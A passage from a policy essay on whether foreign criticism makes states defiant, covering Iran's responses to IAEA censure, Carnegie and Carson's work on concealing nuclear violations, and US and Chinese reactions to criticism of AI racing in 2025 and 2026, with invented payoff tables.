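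Iran's largest increases in enrichment followed attacks on its nuclear program rather than new resolutions. Attackers killed its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Within days parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and fewer inspections, and Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021. In April saboteurs damaged the Natanz plant, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 percent. The Fordow step of November 2022 therefore extended existing 60 percent enrichment to a second plant.

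The cause of Iran's suspension of cooperation in 2025 is harder to identify, because the suspension came about two weeks after both the Board's finding and the first bombs. Iran's law cited the Agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Although Iranian officials have reason to prefer that explanation, it is the better one, because Iran had allowed basic safeguards inspections to continue after every earlier censure. Access narrowed again after more fighting. Inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station since February 2026, according to a statement by the Western powers to the Board, summarised in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The war with the United States began at about that time, roughly three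 months after the most recent resolution.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, connects the censure to the bombing. In a letter reported by Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*, he pointed out that the attacks began less than 24 hours after the June 2025 vote and asked whether the Agency was again providing political cover. Israel must have prepared an attack that large well before the vote. But if Iranian leaders believe that censure prepares the ground for bombing, they will resist it more strongly than they would resist a complaint about paperwork.

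The IAEA Board censures Iran when Iran is already withholding something, so Iran's conduct would probably have worsened somewhat even without a vote. Without any of the resolutions, Iran would very likely still have enriched uranium to 60 percent, and it would still have shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. It might have left the 27 cameras running longer and installed fewer centrifuges in 2024.

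### The referral of September 2026

In September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, its first such report in 20 years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the earlier report led the Council to demand a halt to certain nuclear activities and, when Iran refused, to impose sanctions. Iran's opponents could later offer relief from those sanctions in the 2015 deal. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and either can veto action by the Council.

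Iran's foreign ministry called the resolution "fundamentally irrelevant". Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) 11 days after the vote. In November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said members could pass such a law quickly if the country's leaders decided to, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026). Iran has threatened the kind of exit Japan made over whaling, but its foreign ministry says the country remains bound by the treaty.

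Iran had already stopped most inspections, and leaving the treaty was one of the few large steps it had left, so this restraint doesn't show that it had become more tolerant of criticism. Iranians who want to leave the treaty or build a bomb mostly cite the attacks. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *نائب إيراني: صنع القنبلة النووية بات «مطلباً شعبياً»* (2026), said that changing Iran's nuclear doctrine was a real subject of debate. He pointed out that the United States and Israel had killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader whose religious ruling forbade nuclear weapons.

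Iran has meanwhile offered inspections as part of a wider agreement, which supports the bargaining explanation. Its ambassador to the Agency says safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", but the Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle (The Times of Israel, *US, European powers press Iran to end 'stonewalling' on nuclear site inspections*). Before the June 2025 attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has since been able to verify where that uranium is.

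### How publicity can spread cheating

Criticising one government may also affect how others behave. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising a violation can weaken an agreement in two ways. In what they call the pessimism mechanism, other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and conclude that they would suffer less disgrace for cheating too. In the threat mechanism, other states learn that a particular state is arming, so they arm to protect themselves. The threat mechanism matters in arms control, and would matter in an AI race, but it seldom applies to human rights, because a government that tortures its citizens doesn't usually endanger its neighbours.

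Suppose three neighbouring states have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The values here are invented. Complying is worth 3 to a state if both neighbours comply, and −5 if either is arming. Arming is worth 0 whatever the others do, because the expense of the weapons cancels out the protection they give. A state therefore complies when it thinks there is more than a 62.5 percent chance that both neighbours are complying.

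Now A wrongly suspects B and starts a secret weapons programme. B and C trust each other and think there is an 80 percent chance that A is honest, so complying is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 to each, and they comply. Then a powerful outside state with good intelligence publishes proof of A's programme. If A carries on, complying is worth −5 to B and C, so they arm too. All three states are then in violation, including B, which A had wrongly suspected.

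Publicity does better if it forces A to stop, because then all three comply. So the outside state faces this choice:

| What the outside state does | States arming if A backs down | States arming if A carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishes the proof | 0 | 3 |
| Keeps it secret | 1 (A is never confronted) | 1 |

Publishing leads to fewer violations on average only if the chance that A backs down is above two-thirds. That threshold falls to a half if the secret has a one in four chance of leaking and a leak would make B and C arm, because keeping it secret then leaves an average of 1.5 states arming. The outside state could do better than either publishing or keeping the secret if it could convince A that B was honest, since A was arming only out of fear. Good monitoring can provide evidence of compliance as well as of violations.

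Carnegie and Carson's own model is simpler, with one enforcer, one possible violator and one other state that may copy the violator. The enforcer would rather have one violation than two, so it should hide a violation if the violator won't back down and the other state would copy it, and otherwise make it public.

### What American officials kept quiet

Carnegie and Carson studied 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes from 1967 onwards, using declassified American documents, to see whether the United States behaved this way. By their count, the United States concealed what it knew about five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case, officials thought that the programme was very hard to stop and that others would probably follow. The United States publicised the other eight, including those of Brazil, South Korea and Libya.

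Israel is the best documented of the five. By 1969 U.S. officials had concluded that Israel had a weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek weapons of their own or ask for Soviet nuclear protection. State Department planners warned in a memo that other countries able to build a bomb would be less likely to sign the new treaty. In July Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would not publicly acknowledge its arsenal.

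The *New York Times* reported in July 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb. Officials had expected leaks and were trying to keep Israel's arsenal from being acknowledged, because governments that only suspected it would be under less pressure to respond.

The United States expected pressure to work on South Korea. When it discovered the country's nuclear weapons programme in 1975, it threatened to withhold loans and $225 million a year in military aid. US officials also gave the story to newspapers but did not criticise Seoul openly. South Korea had suspended the whole programme by the end of 1976.

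Publicity can make a government abandon a concession it agreed to in private, an effect the model does not include. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed with Washington to cancel its order for German reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in exchange for arms and security guarantees. Brazil withdrew after the American press found out, presumably because seeming to give in would have hurt its government. Later American pressure angered both Brazil and Argentina so much that the two rivals began cooperating on nuclear technology. Brazil dismantled its weapons programme in 1990.

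The documents are good evidence of what American officials feared. They are much weaker evidence that publicity would have set off a chain of new programmes, because in the five cases where officials most expected one, they tried to avoid the publicity that would have tested their fear. Carnegie and Carson also count a violation as publicised if the United States told other governments privately or authorised a leak, so not all eight of their publicised cases involved public shaming. South Korea, for example, gave way to threats that drew little public attention abroad.

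They also consider other explanations for Washington's silence. A wish to protect friends would not explain its silence about India and Iraq, which were not American allies. Fear of embarrassment if its demands failed fits poorly too, because Washington publicised Brazil's and Argentina's programmes without expecting to stop them. They accept that the Pakistan case remains doubtful, because Washington had other reasons to stay silent there.

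### What secrecy costs

The obvious objection to keeping violations secret is that a state has less reason to comply if it expects someone to cover for it. Suppose A is ambitious, not frightened, and would get 4 from being the only armed state but 3 if everyone complied. If A expects to be exposed, it complies, because it expects B and C to arm in response, which would leave it with 0. If it expects a powerful friend to hide its violation to keep B and C from arming, it arms, so the secrecy causes the first violation.

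Secrecy can also lead states to arm when nobody has cheated. Suppose B and C now think there is only a 60 percent chance that A is honest. If the outside state always finds and publishes violations, B and C can infer from its silence that A is complying, so they comply too. But if it is known to hide violations, they learn nothing from its silence, and complying is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2. B and C then arm, even if A is honest.

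Carnegie and Carson acknowledge this danger of erosion. An enforcer may promise to reveal every violation, but once it finds one it can't reverse, it has a strong reason to break the promise. They suggest giving the job of revealing violations to an international organisation, which has less freedom to hide them. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained stronger powers after the 1991 Gulf War, when the world discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced while the United States stayed silent. They think fear of such erosion was plausibly one reason.

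Carnegie and Carson left Iran out of their study because its case was still open. Under their model, governments should keep quiet about a violator that will not back down and has nervous neighbours, but the Agency reports Iran's refusals to 35 governments, so silence was never really an option. The Western powers also fear the effects of tolerating violations. They told the Board in November 2026 that letting states choose which obligations to fulfil would undermine nuclear monitoring everywhere. The risks of alarming neighbours and of weakening monitoring are both greatest when governments expose a violation and then do nothing effective about it. The September referral may well end that way, because Russia and China can block action by the Security Council.

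## How the United States and China have answered criticism of their AI conduct

No treaty limits how fast a state may develop AI, so critics of the United States and China cannot quote one against them, as Iran's critics can with a treaty Iran signed. Much of the foreign criticism that the two governments have answered since 2025 has concerned other issues, such as copied models or access to chips. When critics did object to the speed of development, both governments refused to slow down. But the loudest American refusals were mostly directed at Americans, and the public record contains no clear sign that foreign criticism made either country race harder.

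### What the critics objected to

Washington accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and Beijing accuses Washington of keeping advanced chips from China. These complaints are about who gets the technology, while criticism of AI racing is about how fast or how safely it is developed. If the United States sold more chips, Chinese developers could go faster. If Chinese companies stopped copying, they might fall further behind, but American companies would have no new reason to be careful. A government's answer to these complaints is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to criticism of racing.

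Criticism of the military use of AI is also a separate issue, because a state can keep officers in charge of its weapons while training larger models as fast as it can.

| Episode | What was at issue | Who objected | What changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Pace and safety | Nobody accused the US directly; other states asked it to sign | Nothing; US policy was already set |
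| European digital rules, 2025 | Market access | The European Union, through regulation | The US threatened tariffs |
| UN debate, September 2025 | Pace and safety | UN bodies, without singling out the US | Nothing |
| Calls for the US to slow down, September 2026 | Pace and safety | Mostly Americans, and the UN Secretary-General | No brake on development |
| Calls for a global slowdown, as China answered them, September 2026 | Pace and safety, mixed with chip controls | Heads of American AI companies | Rhetoric only |
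| Charge of copying models, September 2026 | Copying | American security agencies | China denied it |
| Chip controls, November 2026 | Market access | China's government | The new rule took effect |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Military use | Outside experts, not a rival government | A spoken understanding |

### Paris, the UN and European rules

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI to be safe, open and inclusive. The United States and Britain did not sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and he criticised European rules that burdened American companies.

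This is a poor example of defiance, though it looks like one, because the declaration did not accuse the United States of anything and Vance was there as a critic himself. President Trump had also revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office, three weeks before the summit, so pressure in Paris can't have caused a policy already in place.

That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The General Assembly had just set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Kratsios was rejecting these new institutions before they could criticise anyone, and American policy did not change.

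The dispute with Europe concerned companies more than the American government's conduct. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought unfair to American firms. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes safety commitments for the most advanced models. Criticism had little to do with their decision to accept European demands that their government disliked. They presumably signed because they wanted to sell in Europe and the code helped them comply with a law.

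### Trump's answers to calls for a slowdown

Trump's statements of September 2026 are the clearest American refusals to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September, the day after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to climate change and to the investigation into his 2016 campaign, both of which he has called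 hoaxes. "What they wanna do is stop our progress," he added, "because we're leading China by a lot."

Trump was mainly answering American lawmakers and the heads of American companies, according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General and a prominent critic from outside the country, had urged world leaders four days earlier to put guardrails on AI. But he was addressing every government, and nothing in Trump's remarks suggests they were a response to him.

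In his replies, Trump presented China as the rival that would benefit from a slowdown, not as a critic. He did the same when he defended data centres. After meeting the heads of the AI companies at the White House, he told reporters that Xi would take "every data center that we don't want" (Yadav, *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'*). In these cases, a president used a foreign rival to dismiss critics at home. They give some indication of how easily a leader can do that, but they are not evidence of the effects of foreign criticism.

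Altman also tried flattery, telling *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety. But *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) describes both leaders as rejecting a slowdown. Trump rejected it whether the people asking were alarmed or flattering, so in Terman's terms he was resisting the demand more than defying the critic.

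By November Trump's tone had softened slightly. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech, quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he promised to block "any form of globalist regulation". Kratsios had announced the same policy fourteen months earlier. The milder words could reflect the domestic warnings, the talks with China or just the audience, and nothing Trump said connects them to foreign criticism.

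### Two Chinese answers in two days

Amodei's essay was also, at least partly, foreign criticism of China. He argued that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with Beijing. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese official could therefore read the essay as a plea for joint caution or as a plan to keep China behind.

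The state-run newspaper *Global Times* chose the second reading and called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

News reports differ on what he was replying to. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents the remark as a response to company heads who wanted to slow development, and does not mention the chip controls. The Tribune's *China urges open, inclusive AI development amid US national security concerns* presents it as a response to the claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. If Xinhua is right, Beijing was dismissing criticism of AI racing. If The Tribune is right, it was objecting to being treated as the danger, an objection that many governments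 favouring slower development might also have made.

The next day a journalist asked Guo about the calls for a slowdown and how China assesses AI's risks. This time he didn't accuse anyone of fear-mongering. He said that with AI developing so quickly, governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find the solutions alone. The question may explain his different response, since the critics were the same and only a day had passed, but two press briefings can't prove it. He did not endorse a slowdown in either answer.

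Guo also pointed to the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released on the 14th. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) describes it as an updated classification of AI risks with recommendations for dealing with them. Its release two days after Amodei's essay is weak evidence of a concession, because the authorities had published earlier versions in September 2024 and September 2025, and this one was almost certainly due anyway. The framework also recommends precautions without restricting the speed of development.

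China's wider proposals also began earlier. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals let Beijing criticise American dominance without naming the United States. Their aim is to spread AI more widely rather than to develop it more slowly, so China can pursue them while racing.

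### Copied models and withheld chips

A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. In this technique, called distillation, a developer puts large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than building the same abilities from scratch.

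China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and offered no change in what Chinese companies do. It also said that many AI companies use distillation, and that the United States was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". The defense of distillation fits awkwardly with the denial, since a government that is sure its companies did nothing wrong has less need to point out that others do the same thing. But the ministry may have meant that ordinary distillation is legitimate and that the Americans had exaggerated the rest.

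China is the critic of US chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

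China's threat had some weight, because it controls much of the supply of several metals that chipmakers need. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month. The threat did not stop the rule. There is also no reason to think that Chinese complaints provoked it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in the same article, attributes the new curbs to divisions within Trump's administration.

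The approaching summit may have restrained Washington more than the complaints did. When reporters asked about those divisions, Trump replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American media reports that he had put off tougher limits. Washington seems to have eased off because it wanted the summit to go well, as China seems to have done when it released detainees around such meetings. The restraint was only partial, since the rule on overseas data centres came out two days before Trump landed.

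Xi responded mildly. He told Trump that the two countries should manage the differences they couldn't resolve and keep them from escalating, and the official Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. China's Commerce Ministry had already issued the angry statement, which left Xi free to be friendly.

### One dialogue with two names

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which otherwise match almost word for word.

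The new term, "super intelligence", is Trump's. He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and kept using its own. This let Beijing avoid arguing over the term without appearing to accept it.

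The alarm of the preceding weeks probably did not start the dialogue, although the agreement followed soon after. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already been working on the incident channel in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. Both official texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that officials had already held one. The calls for a slowdown may still have made it easier for both leaders to announce something.

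The agreement also omits what the critics wanted most, a slowdown in AI development. Before the summit Trump said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that this was China's position too. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but he said nothing there about slowing it down. The day after the summit ended, Trump said he would "rather not integrate" American and Chinese work on AI, saying that a country in the lead doesn't open up to others. The two countries can use the channel to warn each other about AI accidents and still race.

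InfoCom also notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. On 28 September, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In that article, Bessent gives a more specific list of possible subjects, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

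In November Bessent said the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as wanting to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sharing test methods could make development safer in both countries without either having to admit it had been reckless. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI at Shenzhen, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

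The most specific result from Shenzhen concerns military use. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

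The new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. An officer who approves every target a computer suggests, after a few seconds on each, still counts as "involved". Until one of the governments publishes a rule for its own forces, outsiders have only Bessent's account of what the leaders said, and neither army has to change what it does.

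## When criticism of AI racing would harden a state

No study appears to have directly tested whether foreign criticism makes a government race harder on AI. No known experiment has exposed people to foreign criticism of how fast their own country is developing AI, and governments' official replies to criticism in 2025 and 2026 show no clear effect. Forecasts therefore have to rely on evidence from criticism over human rights, climate pledges, whaling and nuclear weapons, some of which applies to AI much better than the rest.

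### Six conditions

| What makes hardening more likely | Strength of the evidence | Fit with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The critic is a rival in the same race | Fair on opinion and on what governments promise, weak on conduct | Close |
| The criticism attacks the nation, not a policy | Fair, but from one country | Moderate |
| The target has no half-kept promise of its own | Fair, from American experiments about an imaginary future | Poor until states make AI pledges |
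| The government controls who hears the criticism | Fairly good for China, thin elsewhere | Close for China, partial for the United States |
| Defiance wins votes or elite support | Cases with several plausible causes | Close for elites, doubtful for voters |
| The state can hide the work | Weak | Uncertain |

Of the conditions that make criticism backfire, rivalry best fits AI racing, because a rival that criticizes racing has a motive that human rights critics usually lack. Washington gains little if Chinese women get better legal protection, but it would gain a longer lead if Chinese laboratories slowed down. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to distrust American criticism of AI racing, even when it is sincere. They can also easily reply that the United States is racing too, and Chow and Levin found that counter-accusations work best when they concern similar and recent conduct.

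Critics of AI can choose a narrower target than critics of a government's human rights record usually can. They can criticize one company for not running a safety test, which lets the government respond as the regulator rather than the accused. This may not help much where officials treat AI as a national project.

Criticism is more effective when a government has only partly kept a promise, as in Tingley and Tomz's climate experiments. But neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to limit the pace of AI, so critics can't yet hold either government to such a promise.

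Control over the audience matters most in China, where state media choose which foreign criticism most people hear. Gruffydd-Jones notes that backlashes have generally occurred where governments had already described foreign pressure in defensive nationalist terms. An American president can't censor the press, but he can turn a foreign official's remark into front-page news by attacking it.

### Would voters reward defiance?

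*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults in which 64 percent held that view, including 54 percent of Republicans, and only 8 percent thought development too slow. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. A foreign critic who wanted slower development would have many potential allies in the United States.

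According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want AI slowed but not stopped, and most think the United States must develop it faster than China does. Many people hold both views, which conflict only if China doesn't slow down too. Critics who ask only the United States to slow down therefore run into the worry about China, which they could mostly avoid by asking both countries.

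Polls that make people choose between slowing AI and staying ahead of China get less consistent answers. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) cites a Politico poll in which people split on whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. In that poll, 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent favored carrying on (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

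President Trump needs Republicans more than he needs the average American, and Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican called it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. So defiance might please many of his supporters. It hasn't won over the wider public, since 67 percent of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

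The reward from elites looks more dependable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies, particularly in the United States and China, invoke national security to oppose regulation. It cites, for example, Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A politician who defied Chinese criticism of American racing would please companies that already want fewer rules.

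Foreign critics would probably find fewer allies in China. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a KPMG survey in which 69 percent of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) reports that researchers at University College London found Chinese attitudes "strikingly positive".

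People can like AI and still want rules for it. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities, 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it.

The best comparison between countries is a December 2025 experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Overall, people chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). They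 preferred national rules, while Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

A critic in China would therefore do better to ask for stronger Chinese rules than for a slower pace or foreign supervision. But these surveys measure opinions before any foreign criticism, which could change them. American criticism reduced support for women's rights among Chinese people who had initially favoured them.

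### What experiments on racing show

The closest test of race rhetoric is an older American experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a national security official's argument for staying ahead of China. Others read either Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war or a similar warning with Stephen Hawking's appeal to common humanity.

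The nationalist argument had little effect on support for military AI or for cooperation with China. Musk's warning reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 percent, while Hawking's had little effect. Perhaps the nationalist message failed because everyone had already read about an arms race. The result gives some reason to doubt that a single message about an AI race shifts public opinion much, but none of the messages included foreign criticism of the United States.

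*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that measured behaviour instead of opinions. Pairs of people played a race in which a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know which round would be the last.

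The researchers had predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the players did not. In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest model. These analyses also found that falling behind encouraged unsafe choices, although that result was less robust.

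When Washington publicly accuses China of racing recklessly, Americans also hear that a rival is cutting corners. Many already think their country is behind. In the Pew poll, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. Criticism could therefore harden the critic's own country, much as Carnegie and Carson feared that exposing one nuclear programme would lead neighbours to arm. The experimental results may not apply to governments, however, because players risk only their own payoffs, while a government has advisers, laws and far more time to think.

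### How a state could hide AI work

A leader who thinks the country must keep pace in AI has a reason to satisfy critics on whatever they can see and keep racing where they can't, and there are at least three ways to do this.

- Undisclosed training runs. A developer trains a large model without announcing it. If reviewers count only runs above a certain size, it can also split some of the work into smaller runs.
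- Models used only internally. A company delays the public release but lets its own engineers use the new model to write code and design the next one. Reviewers who count product launches would record a slowdown while the race speeds up.
- Military programmes. A government moves a project into a classified defence budget, where it has an accepted reason for secrecy and where civilian scientists can't see enough to complain.

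The equipment is hard to conceal. Frontier AI relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and on chips from a few suppliers, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so supervisors could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. But photographs of a data centre from above don't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

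MIRI, a research group that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, proposes that governments monitor or ban training runs above certain sizes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as a solid start. This monitoring would make it harder to hide a training run, but would do less to detect a finished model in private use.

Concealment also has drawbacks. A company that keeps its best model private gives up sales and has less to show investors, and an army that takes over a project may lose engineers who want to publish. Human rights research offers only weak evidence that criticism drives governments to hidden abuses. The danger that criticism would drive AI work into hiding is plausible mostly because using a model internally is so easy to arrange.

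### Washington accuses Beijing

Suppose the American president says on television that China is racing recklessly and must stop. The reform at issue is an independent safety test that would delay each new leading Chinese model by three months. As in the leader's choice described earlier, Beijing adopts the test only if its reasons to comply outweigh its reasons to refuse. All the numbers are invented.

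| | Before the accusation | Few Chinese people hear it | State media publicise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside cost of refusing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Domestic pressure for the test | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Reasons to adopt the test** | **4** | **5** | **4** |
| Cost of a three-month delay | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty for seeming to give in | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Reasons to refuse** | **6** | **7** | **10** |

The outside cost rises by only 1 because Washington already restricts chip sales and has less left to withhold. If few people hear the accusation, Beijing remains 2 units short of adopting the test. If state media publicise it, the gap grows to 6. Some Chinese scientists who wanted the test then keep quiet, because supporting it now sounds like agreeing with the Americans.

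That makes refusal firmer, but it doesn't yet make China race harder. Suppose a crash programme with fewer safety checks would bring 2 units of benefit by pleasing hardliners and developers, and 4 units of loss through spending and accidents. After the publicised accusation, the programme would also show independence, which raises the benefit to 4, but extra losses imposed from outside raise the total loss to 5. Beijing still wouldn't start it unless the benefit of showing independence rose from 2 to more than 3, and a leader can usually get most of that benefit by giving an angry speech instead.

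This scenario meets the conditions of rivalry, publicity and no prior pledge, so open refusal is the most likely result. Actual acceleration seems less likely and would be hard to prove afterwards because China was already trying to catch up.

### A mixed panel reports on both

Now suppose both governments have made their own pledges, for example to test every leading model before anyone uses it, even inside the company. A panel with scientists from both countries reports that both governments have missed their pledges. The reform is again the test with its three-month delay, and Beijing starts from the same position.

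| | Before the report | Beijing expects Washington to comply too | Beijing doubts it | Beijing thinks Washington is pulling ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside cost of refusing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Domestic pressure for the test | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Reasons to adopt the test** | **4** | **7** | **7** | **7** |
| Cost of a three-month delay | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty for seeming to give in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
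| **Reasons to refuse** | **6** | **5** | **7** | **9** |

The penalty for complying stays low and domestic pressure to comply rises because Chinese scientists signed the report and Beijing wrote the pledge. Beijing complies if it expects Washington to do the same, because a delay hurts it less when its rival delays too.

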